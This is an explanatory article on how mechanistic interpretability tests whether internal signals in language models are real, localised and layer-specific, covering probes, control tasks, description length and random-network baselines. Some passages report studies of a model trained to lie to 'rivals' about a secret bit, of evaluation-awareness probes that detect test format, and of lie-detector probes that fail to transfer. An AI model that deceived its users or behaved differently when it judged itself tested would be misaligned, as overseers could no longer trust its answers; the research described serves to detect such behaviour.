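# Whether mechanistic interpretability can show that a signal inside a model is real, has a location and belongs to particular layers

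## What it means to say that a model has an internal signal

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs from the numbers inside them. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, ends in a claim that the model has an internal signal for some property, such as the truth of a statement, an emotion, or the fact that someone is testing the model. The claim often includes a location, such as a particular component or "the middle layers". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists hidden intentions such as deception among the things that call for looking inside a model, because behavioural tests cover only outputs. A real signal that tracked deception would therefore be very useful. But researchers use "real" for several findings, and evidence for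 one is often not evidence for another.

### How a transformer produces activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding for each token. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) follows the phrase "The man I saw yesterday" through Pythia-70m, a small model from an open family built for research. The phrase becomes five tokens, each with a vector of 512 numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, six in Pythia-70m and often dozens in larger models.

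Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several units called attention heads, and only it can move information between token positions. For example, a head can move information from "man" to "yesterday". The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a bank of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received, rather than overwriting it.

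The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Write h₀ for the embedding, and a and m for the outputs of the attention part and the MLP. Then after three layers, leaving aside some rescaling, the stream holds

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃.

Solinsky and Pakhomov compare the stream to a river and the layer outputs to its tributaries. After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the closeness of each match sets the probability that the token comes next. An activation is any list of numbers that the network computes at one point for one input.

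Because each component adds its own term to the sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and see how the output changes. Later layers receive the whole sum, so information that layer 3 wrote can still be in the stream at layer 20, even if layer 20 doesn't use it.

### Why a direction might stand for a property

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number. In older language models, researchers noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If the hypothesis holds for a feature, the length of an activation's projection onto the feature's direction measures how strongly the feature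 is present, and adding more of that direction to the activation strengthens the feature.

Researchers often describe signals as directions rather than individual neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. A space with many dimensions has room for far more of these directions than it has dimensions.

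The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it and that success with one feature in one model does not carry over to the next. They argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it names the model, the place in the model, the exact feature and the dataset. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why the exact feature matters. Linear classifiers trained on the network's activations reached only 62–75% accuracy when distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% when distinguishing "mine"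 from "yours". The network did encode the pieces linearly, but by owner rather than by colour, the description researchers had tried first.

### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's activations to predict some property. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the property is decodable.

Three of the other main instruments alter the model's computation. Ablation deletes a component's output or replaces it with a neutral value, such as its average. Activation patching takes an activation from the model's run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, without being given a list of properties to look for.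 In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, researchers used an SAE to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning that feature up steered the model's text towards the bridge.

Many studies test such methods on indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

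### Four meanings of "real"

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "The key to the cabinet *is*" and "The keys to the cabinet *are*". Suppose a researcher reports that a model has a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural.

In the weakest sense, a model has an internal signal for grammatical number if number can be decoded from its activations. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in masked words. The activations at nouns and unmasked verbs removed nearly all uncertainty about number in every layer. This is a modest result because even a network with random weights gives "key" and "keys" different embeddings, and a probe that has seen labelled examples of both words can sort them. Such worries led researchers to develop control tasks for probes.

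A stronger claim is that training put the signal there. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of Pythia models from different stages of training. After 512 steps the models still gave the singular verb a higher probability whatever the subject was, although the singular and plural nouns had different embeddings from the start. By step 2,000, out of 143,000, ten versions of one model reached a median accuracy of 96.9%. Between those steps, training had built something that links the noun's embedding to the verb. But a trained model can also contain a signal that a given task does not depend on. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the SAE features on plural nouns in Pythia-70m affected the verb when altered. The others may well serve another purpose, such as a later choice between "it" and "they", so "unused"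 can only mean unused for a given task.

To show that a model uses a signal, a researcher has to change the information in it and check that the model's behaviour changes as that information predicts. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this in BERT. They used a series of probes to find a few directions that separate singular from plural subjects. If λ is an activation's coordinate along one of these directions, their intervention replaces it with λ − αλ. Setting α to 1 makes the coordinate zero, and setting it to 2 reverses the coordinate's sign. When they applied the intervention with eight directions and α = 5 at every token position in layer 8, BERT went from 91.7% correct verbs to 84.6% incorrect ones.

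If the intervention had merely damaged the model, it would have been left guessing, with accuracy of about 50%. Instead it systematically chose the wrong verbs, which is much better evidence that the directions carry number. An α of 5 pushes the coordinate to −4λ, well past the mirror image and perhaps outside the network's ordinary range, but milder settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects. Hao and Linzen also applied the intervention to words other than nouns and verbs, where number should not matter, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. The same operation along eight random directions raised its perplexity on them, a measure of poor prediction, by a factor of 52.8. Larger and newer models also use number signals in this way. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports interventions on a number axis in models ranging from GPT-2 Small (124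 million parameters) to a version of Qwen2.5 (32 billion).

Even then, a signal's name may not match how the model uses it. A signal named "singular versus plural", for example, may mark only plurals. In Pythia-70m, removing the plural features from a plural subject produced singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject produced plural ones, but the corresponding singular features worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of a mark. Yao and colleagues found the same asymmetry in individual neurons of Pythia-1b, which were highly active on plural subjects but no more active on singular nouns than on words that are not nouns. A probe with only two labels would not reveal this asymmetry. Some features were narrower still, such as one that responded to plural nouns for people, like "children", and one that affected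 the verb only when other words separated it from the subject.

The word "subject" in the label also needs checking. The fully trained Pythia-1b made its remaining errors on sentences where another noun of the opposite number came before the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) raises the possibility that models get agreement right through specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule. A signal for the number of a prominent nearby noun would look like a signal for subject number whenever the two numbers match, so only test sentences where they differ can show which signal the model has.

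### Location and depth

A signal is localisable if a small set of components carries it. A model can use a signal that is not localisable. When Hao and Linzen intervened in layer 8 at the subject's position alone, BERT's accuracy fell only to 57.5%, far short of the reversal they got by intervening at all positions. Some of their sentences contain a second clue to the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", for example, the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. In such sentences, the information had spread across more than one position.

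Yao and colleagues had more success with components. They measured the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities Pythia-1b gives the right and wrong verbs, which averaged 3.48. Replacing the outputs of just 18 neurons and one attention head with their averages cut this by 78%, to 0.76. Patching the same components from the sentence with the opposite subject moved it to −2.29, 83% of the way to that sentence's own score of −3.48. Yao and colleagues do not consider these components the whole mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

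Although the mechanism is compact, it spans almost the whole depth of the model rather than belonging to one layer. Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject, in layers from 1 to 12. The head is in layer 13, and the other eight neurons are in layers 14 and 15.

A signal is layer-specific if its presence or its effect depends on depth, and it can be present at layers where it has no effect. In BERT, a probe could decode number from the noun at every layer, but Lasri and colleagues found that erasing number there harmed agreement only up to layer 8. Erasing it at the masked verb did harm only after layer 9. By then the information had moved, and number was still decodable at the noun but no longer needed there for agreement. The claim "the signal is in layer 10" would therefore be true of the noun if it meant that number can be decoded there, but false if it meant that the model uses it there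 for agreement.

### Harding's conditions for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something rather than merely correlating with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns each of three conditions that many of them accept into a test on a neural network.

The information condition requires that the activations contain information about the property. A successful probe establishes this, because its error on examples it was not trained on sets a lower limit on how much information the activations contain. On their own, probing experiments test only this condition.

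Under the use condition, the system must use that information to perform its task. Harding's test is an idealised intervention, "ablate", which makes the property harder to read for every probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, and leaves information about all other properties intact. If the output then gets worse, the system was using the information. Erasure and ablation experiments approximate this test. Leaving all other information intact is hard, and Harding uses an agreement sentence to show why it matters. Suppose a researcher removes grammatical number from BERT's activations for "The man with the children [MASK] at us", and the model can no longer choose between "waves" and "wave". If the intervention also scrambled the model's analysis of the sentence's structure, the failure might have nothing to do with number, so it would not prove that the model uses number.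 Hao and Linzen's check on words without number partly guards against this kind of mistake.

Finally, the activation must be able to misrepresent the property, which means being wrong about a particular input while still being generally informative. The test is a "correct" intervention, which shifts what the activation indicates towards the truth. If the output improves, the activation had been misrepresenting the input. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If its signal for the subject's number indicates plural, and setting it to singular changes the output to "is", the signal was wrong. If the signal already indicates singular, the error comes from somewhere else. This condition bears most directly on whether an activation should be called a signal, because it can be wrong only if there is something it is supposed to indicate.

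Steering towards a chosen value can approximate a correction. Patching can too, but Harding points out that the researcher then has to assume that the run supplying the activation represented its own input correctly.

Training is not one of the three conditions, but it is part of the theoretical background to them. Harding draws partly on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose theory ties representation to functions that learning or selection has stabilised. On that view, a network with random weights represents nothing, however accurately a probe can decode information from it.

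Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. No experiment can check every plausible probe or hold every other property fixed, so representation tested this way comes in degrees. How much is enough depends on what the explanation is for.

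## Reading a signal with a probe, and the controls that reading needs

Most claims that a model has an internal signal begin with a probe. Probes need little compute, leave the model unchanged and succeed on many properties. That broad success is hard to interpret, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model.

### A probing experiment from start to finish

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, looked for emotions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their data were 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. For example, "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" is labeled "angry". They ran each description through the model and saved the activations at 29 depths (the token embeddings and the output of each of the 28 layers). At each depth, they averaged the activations over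 the tokens to get one vector h of 3,072 numbers per description.

They then trained a separate probe at every depth. The standard linear probe is

p = softmax(Ah + b).

With ten emotions, A is a grid of 10 × 3,072 numbers, with one row per emotion, and b is a list of ten more. Row k gives emotion k a score, sₖ = Aₖ·h + bₖ, and the softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one:

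pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, to minimize the average of −log p(correct label) over the training examples. Each row of A is a direction in activation space, so a successful linear probe also gives a candidate direction for the signal.

This probe has over 30,000 adjustable numbers and only 3,200 training descriptions, so it could fit those descriptions perfectly without finding a pattern that holds for new ones. Bollepally and colleagues therefore penalised large weights and set aside 800 other descriptions for a final test. They chose the penalty strength and the best layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the 3,200 and scoring on the remaining fifth, with a different fifth held out each time. They ran the chosen probe on the 800 only after making these choices. Its accuracy at layer 11 in identifying the emotion was 63.6%,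 compared with 10% for guessing.

A probe can decode emotion from Llama's activations, but it was trained on thousands of labelled examples and may have learned to recognise emotions itself, using the activations as little more than a transcript of the text. The wording may also make the emotion so obvious that a classifier with no access to Llama would do nearly as well. Or the activations may encode some other property that correlates with the labels in this dataset. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post by one of the inventors of control tasks, illustrates the problem with a camera. A neural network can learn to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to recognise them.

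### Shuffled labels

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the training examples, retrain the probe and test it against the true labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this control. Shuffled labels have no connection with the activations, so the score should drop to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure has an error, or the researcher has tried so many probes that one did well by luck.

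When probes are trained on many layers, the best one can score above chance by luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a medical question correctly. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the real labels the probes scored 0.71–0.77. With shuffled labels the average over all layers was 0.488, but for one model and style of question the best layer reached 0.622. Anyone who reports the best of many layers should therefore compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels rather than with 0.5.

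Shuffling the labels rules out only luck and faulty procedure, so the paper's conclusion from this test, that its probes read correctness and not spurious structure, is too strong. Suppose the models did better on short questions, and the probe had learned to detect question length instead of correctness. Shuffling the labels would break their link with length too, so the score would still fall to chance.

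### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling is also too easy a test of how much the probe itself contributes. Because the labels are shuffled example by example, nothing the probe memorises in training helps it later. In a real task, the same words appear in training and test, so memorising their labels helps. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore built random tasks on which memorising helps too.

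Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these random assignments during its training. A probe can learn them only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising that word's tag, so it can only guess for words absent from the probe's training data.

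Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The figures below are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
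| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The three probes score almost the same on real parts of speech but very differently on random ones. The large MLP probe, itself a neural network, got 92.8% of the random labels right, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. It may not have memorised the real tags, but it clearly could have memorised most of them. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right.

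In the dependency task, the probe must find the word that governs each word in the sentence. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, has a selectivity of 6.6. (The 16.7 in the paper's running text is for a version trained with dropout.) The MLP did slightly better on the control than on the dependency task.

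Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it mostly failed to make the MLPs more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy on parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also noticed that the large MLP often mistagged "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe was more often right. They suspected that the MLP had picked up "plural" and "proper noun" as separate signals and combined them, which would mean that the probe had created the category rather than found it in the model.

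Control tasks work best for properties of words. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* notes that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. This limits their use here, because truth and emotion are usually properties of a sentence or more. An alternative is to randomise labels using some other feature that recurs between training and test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with position. Its probes predict whether patching with a given hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe can learn only the position's success rate. All 50 real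 probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting something besides position.

### The objection from information theory

Results like these seem to favour simple probes, since a simple probe has less capacity to learn the task for itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. If T is the property and R the activation, they take the aim of probing to be the mutual information

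I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. But a probe q has an expected loss, H_q(T | R), that can never be smaller than H(T | R), so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A better probe brings this lower limit closer to the true amount of information in the activations. A researcher who wants to estimate that amount should therefore use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds the property in the representation and one that "learns the task".

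The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that applying any function f to a sentence S cannot add information about its parts of speech T, so I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S). A layer's activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the function is reversible and the activations hold exactly as much information as the sentence.

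Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts always produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved this for standard decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. Given random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final activation. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. In these models, then, every layer holds as much information about a property as the text does. A perfect probe would measure how well English text determines the property, and would reveal nothing about the model.

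Real probes can miss information that an activation contains, as the paper's own experiment shows. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector whatever its context. For English parts of speech, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, out of an initial 3.61. For Turkish, fastText did better, with 0.23 bits remaining against 0.36 for BERT. With a perfect probe, BERT could not do worse, since an activation that identifies the whole sentence also identifies the word, and hence its fastText vector. BERT's activations contained the information, but the probe could not learn to extract it from the available data. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, which need more context, it did better in all eleven, but by no more than about 12% of the initial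 uncertainty.

Representations therefore differ in how easily a limited probe can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction". They also object to control tasks. A lookup table is the best way to solve a control task, so selectivity penalises memorisation, although much of knowing a language is memorised vocabulary. They propose instead to subtract the information available from a simpler version of the representation, such as the word alone. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments, so the dispute matters less in practice than it might seem.

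*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines 𝒱-information, which fits what probes do. It is the information that a reader can extract using only a permitted family of predictors 𝒱, such as linear ones. Unlike mutual information, it can grow through computation. For example, an encrypted letter and its decrypted copy contain the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but someone without the key can read only the decrypted copy. If 𝒱 is the linear predictors, restricting the probe to linear functions is part of the definition of the quantity rather than a handicap.

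A linear probe also suits a transformer because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, apart from some rescaling, so they can pick up linearly decodable information in one step. Testing whether they do requires interventions. *Conditional probing* (2021) combines this idea with a baseline. One probe receives the activation together with a baseline such as the word's embedding, and another receives only the baseline. The difference between their scores measures what the activation adds.

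### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by counting how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. If they already share a probe p, she can send the labels in

−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, which is the probe's ordinary training loss in different units. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so a fair count must include the cost of getting it to him.

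In the "online" version of the code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at examples t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. She sends the first block with no probe at all, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. After each block, she and Bob train the same probe on everything sent so far, and she uses it to encode the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^(S−1) log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

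where θᵢ are the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ examples. If the activations lay the property out clearly, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorise word after word, the blocks stay expensive for much longer. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. Its length is KL(β‖α) − E_θ∼β Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), where the first term is the cost of the weights. That cost grows as their trained distribution β moves away from a distribution α agreed in advance.

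Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, before context is added, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Judged by accuracy, ELMo encodes the random tags better. But the real tags had shorter description lengths, at 163 kilobits against 267 for the random tags with the variational code, and 173 against 302 with the online code. Training with the variational code also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. It left 33 and 49 neurons in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones eight times, and description length never did.

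This largely settles the argument over simple and complex probes, because a complex probe is allowed but its complexity lengthens the code. It doesn't help with the other two worries, because a word that gives the label away, or a second property that always accompanies the label, also produces a short code.

### Input-only baselines

To find out how well the wording alone predicts the label, a researcher can train a classifier on the text. The classifier usually uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word or word fragment occurs in it, with more weight on the rarer ones. In the emotion experiment, TF-IDF reached 54.6%, against 63.6% for the probe and 10% for guessing. Word counts therefore achieved about five sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing, without running Llama. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts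 questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of mental difficulty used in education. It found that TF-IDF alone reached 73%, against 16.7% for guessing.

A stricter version of the test uses inputs whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's query calls for, and included 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes were right on 79.1% of these, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that saw only the text, one of which used sentence embeddings from another neural network. This is good evidence that the probes' accuracy does not come from the cues those classifiers use.

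Beating an input-only baseline shows that the model's computation has made the property easier to extract than the baseline could make it. It doesn't show that the activations contain information the text lacks, which the data-processing inequality rules out. A stronger text classifier might still close the gap, so the strength of the result depends on the strength of the baseline, and word counts are a weak baseline.

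### Correlated properties and new distributions

It is harder to catch a probe that detects a correlated property instead of the one the researcher had in mind. The correlated property may be present in the activations, easy to extract and impossible to detect by counting words. Researchers can expose the problem by testing the probe on data where the two properties are not correlated.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts, but benchmark questions also look different, often with a fixed layout and lettered options. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after matching the lengths of the prompts, and it identified 98.8% of benchmark questions. She then had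 another model rewrite ordinary user prompts in benchmark format. The probe classed 94.5% of these as tests, but none of the casually worded test prompts, so it had learned the format.

Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten user prompts and recognised every casual test prompt, so the activations do contain something that separates the classes independently of format. But it may not be awareness of testing. The casual test prompts all came from a single dialogue dataset, used as a stand-in, and the probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the sources.

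*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines an extreme case in which two properties agree on every training example. A model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model's task is to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot tell them apart. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a as a detector of truth has an AUROC of exactly 1 − a as a detector of the prescribed answer.

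In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to lie to rivals every time, the probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, ranking them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still decodable. The first probe's low score therefore did not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, though, and the bit appears explicitly in the prompt, so this probe may only be decoding a retained copy of the prompt.

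Ordinary held-out tests do not reveal this. In a related experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model under the same instructions to deceive. Both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations, one scored 0.986 for truth and the other 0.080.

Truth probes show the same weakness on less artificial data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the type of truth or lying they were trained on. One of them, trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying, scored only about 0.28 on the paper's datasets for five other types of truth. Training on all the types together produced high scores on every type, so the failure to transfer did not mean that the model lacked a general truth direction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight published linear probes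 for truth, lies and deception and found that they differed mainly in their training data. One of them, trained on bare factual statements, can perform poorly when the statements are part of a chat.

A test on new data rules out a correlate of the signal only if the two are no longer correlated in that data. The format probe would have kept its score on a second benchmark, because most benchmarks share the format. The researcher has to name a rival explanation and then find or build examples for which the two explanations predict different probe outputs.

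### Is the property a main axis of the representation?

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the property may not be one of the main axes along which the model arranges its inputs. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that even a perfect linear probe is not enough to show that it is. With enough random features of an input, a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying property of it, so successful decoding may just mean that the representation is large.

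Their definition of the stronger claim starts from a set of factors z that generate the inputs, such as the positions of objects in a picture. Let z̃ be those factors, rescaled to have unit variance and no correlation with each other. A network f has a "linear world model" of the factors, with residual level σ², if its activations have the form

f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x),

where μ is constant, ε is uncorrelated with z̃, and E‖ε(x)‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖². Here ‖W‖² is the variance in the activations that the factors account for, and ε is everything else. When σ² is small, the activations vary mostly because the factors do.

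The main test reverses the probe and predicts the activations from the factors:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f‖².

The two predictions can have very different scores. If an activation consists of 768 independent numbers with equal variance, one of which is an object's horizontal position, an ordinary probe recovers the position perfectly, with an R² of 1. Predicting the activation from the position explains only one of the 768 numbers, so R²_rev is about 0.001. Two further tests check whether the factors line up with the directions in which the activations vary most, and whether a probe trained under one condition still works under another.

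In a simulation with two known factors, Kutluozen and colleagues trained the same network with and without a penalty on large weights. The factors were perfectly decodable both times, but the R² of the reverse prediction (R²_rev) was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. They then probed DINOv3, an image model from Meta, for twelve position coordinates of cartoon people and animals. The ordinary probe had an R² of 0.88, but R²_rev was only 0.18. Twelve factors cannot explain all of the variance, so a fairer comparison is with the most that any twelve could explain linearly. In one of the two drawing styles, the positions reached 35% of that maximum, compared with 5% in an untrained copy of the model. The positions were easier to decode from larger DINOv3 models than from smaller ones, but they explained a smaller share of the variance. Probes trained on one drawing style partly worked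 on the other, where the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested only image models, although their method would apply unchanged to language models. A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but the signal may still be real. The tests give little weight to sparse or superposed directions, which we would expect in a language model if the superposition hypothesis is right. A signal can also matter when it occupies few dimensions. Hao and Linzen reversed most of BERT's verb choices by altering eight directions in a 768-dimensional space.

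## Tests on networks where the right answer is known

The controls for probes change the labels, the data or the probe, but researchers can also change the model. If they run a method on a network whose contents they already know, they can check whether the result is correct. The simplest choice is an untrained network, which has learned nothing, so any learned signal the method reports there is an error. The other choice is a system with a planted mechanism, which the method should find.

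### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known false alarm of this kind, which comes from brain imaging. The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. For each voxel, a small block of the scan, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. They counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than one time in a thousand. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 met this threshold, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

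A one-in-a-thousand threshold applied 8,064 times lets through about eight voxels by chance on average, and these tend to clump because neighbouring voxels vary together. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds. For the journal version of the study, they checked brain-imaging papers from 2008 in five journals and found that between a quarter and two fifths had made no such correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize and, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, changed how researchers think about these corrections.

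The journal version also warns of an error that the correction doesn't fix. If researchers select the voxels with the strongest correlation and then report that correlation from the same data, they overstate it. The best score among many probed layers is inflated in the same way.

### An untrained BERT

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a language model. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. In every layer, they tested whether the principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with sentiment. Some correlations were nominally significant (p < 0.05), and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

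The correlations are the salmon over again. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive it. The probe has a better reason to succeed, because even a random network gives each word a vector of its own. Suppose that word w has the random embedding e_w and occurs c_w times in a sentence of n words. Leaving aside what the layers do, the averaged activation is

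x̄ = (1/n) Σ_w c_w e_w,

and a linear probe with weights a computes the score

a·x̄ = (1/n) Σ_w c_w (a·e_w).

The probe gives every word a fixed weight, a·e_w, and averages the weights of the words in the sentence. It therefore works as a word-count classifier, much like the TF-IDF baselines for probes. It can't set the weights of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens independently, because the vector a has only 768 numbers, but it can learn that "wonderful" counts in favour of a film and "boring" counts against it.

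Random layers blur this information without removing it, because the embedding remains part of the residual stream.

### A significance test against randomised copies

A probe on a trained network should therefore beat the same probe on untrained ones, and not just beat guessing. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a significance test. They choose a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. They calculate it for the trained network, which gives T_obs, and for B copies of the network with fresh random weights. The p-value is

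p = (1 + number of copies with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

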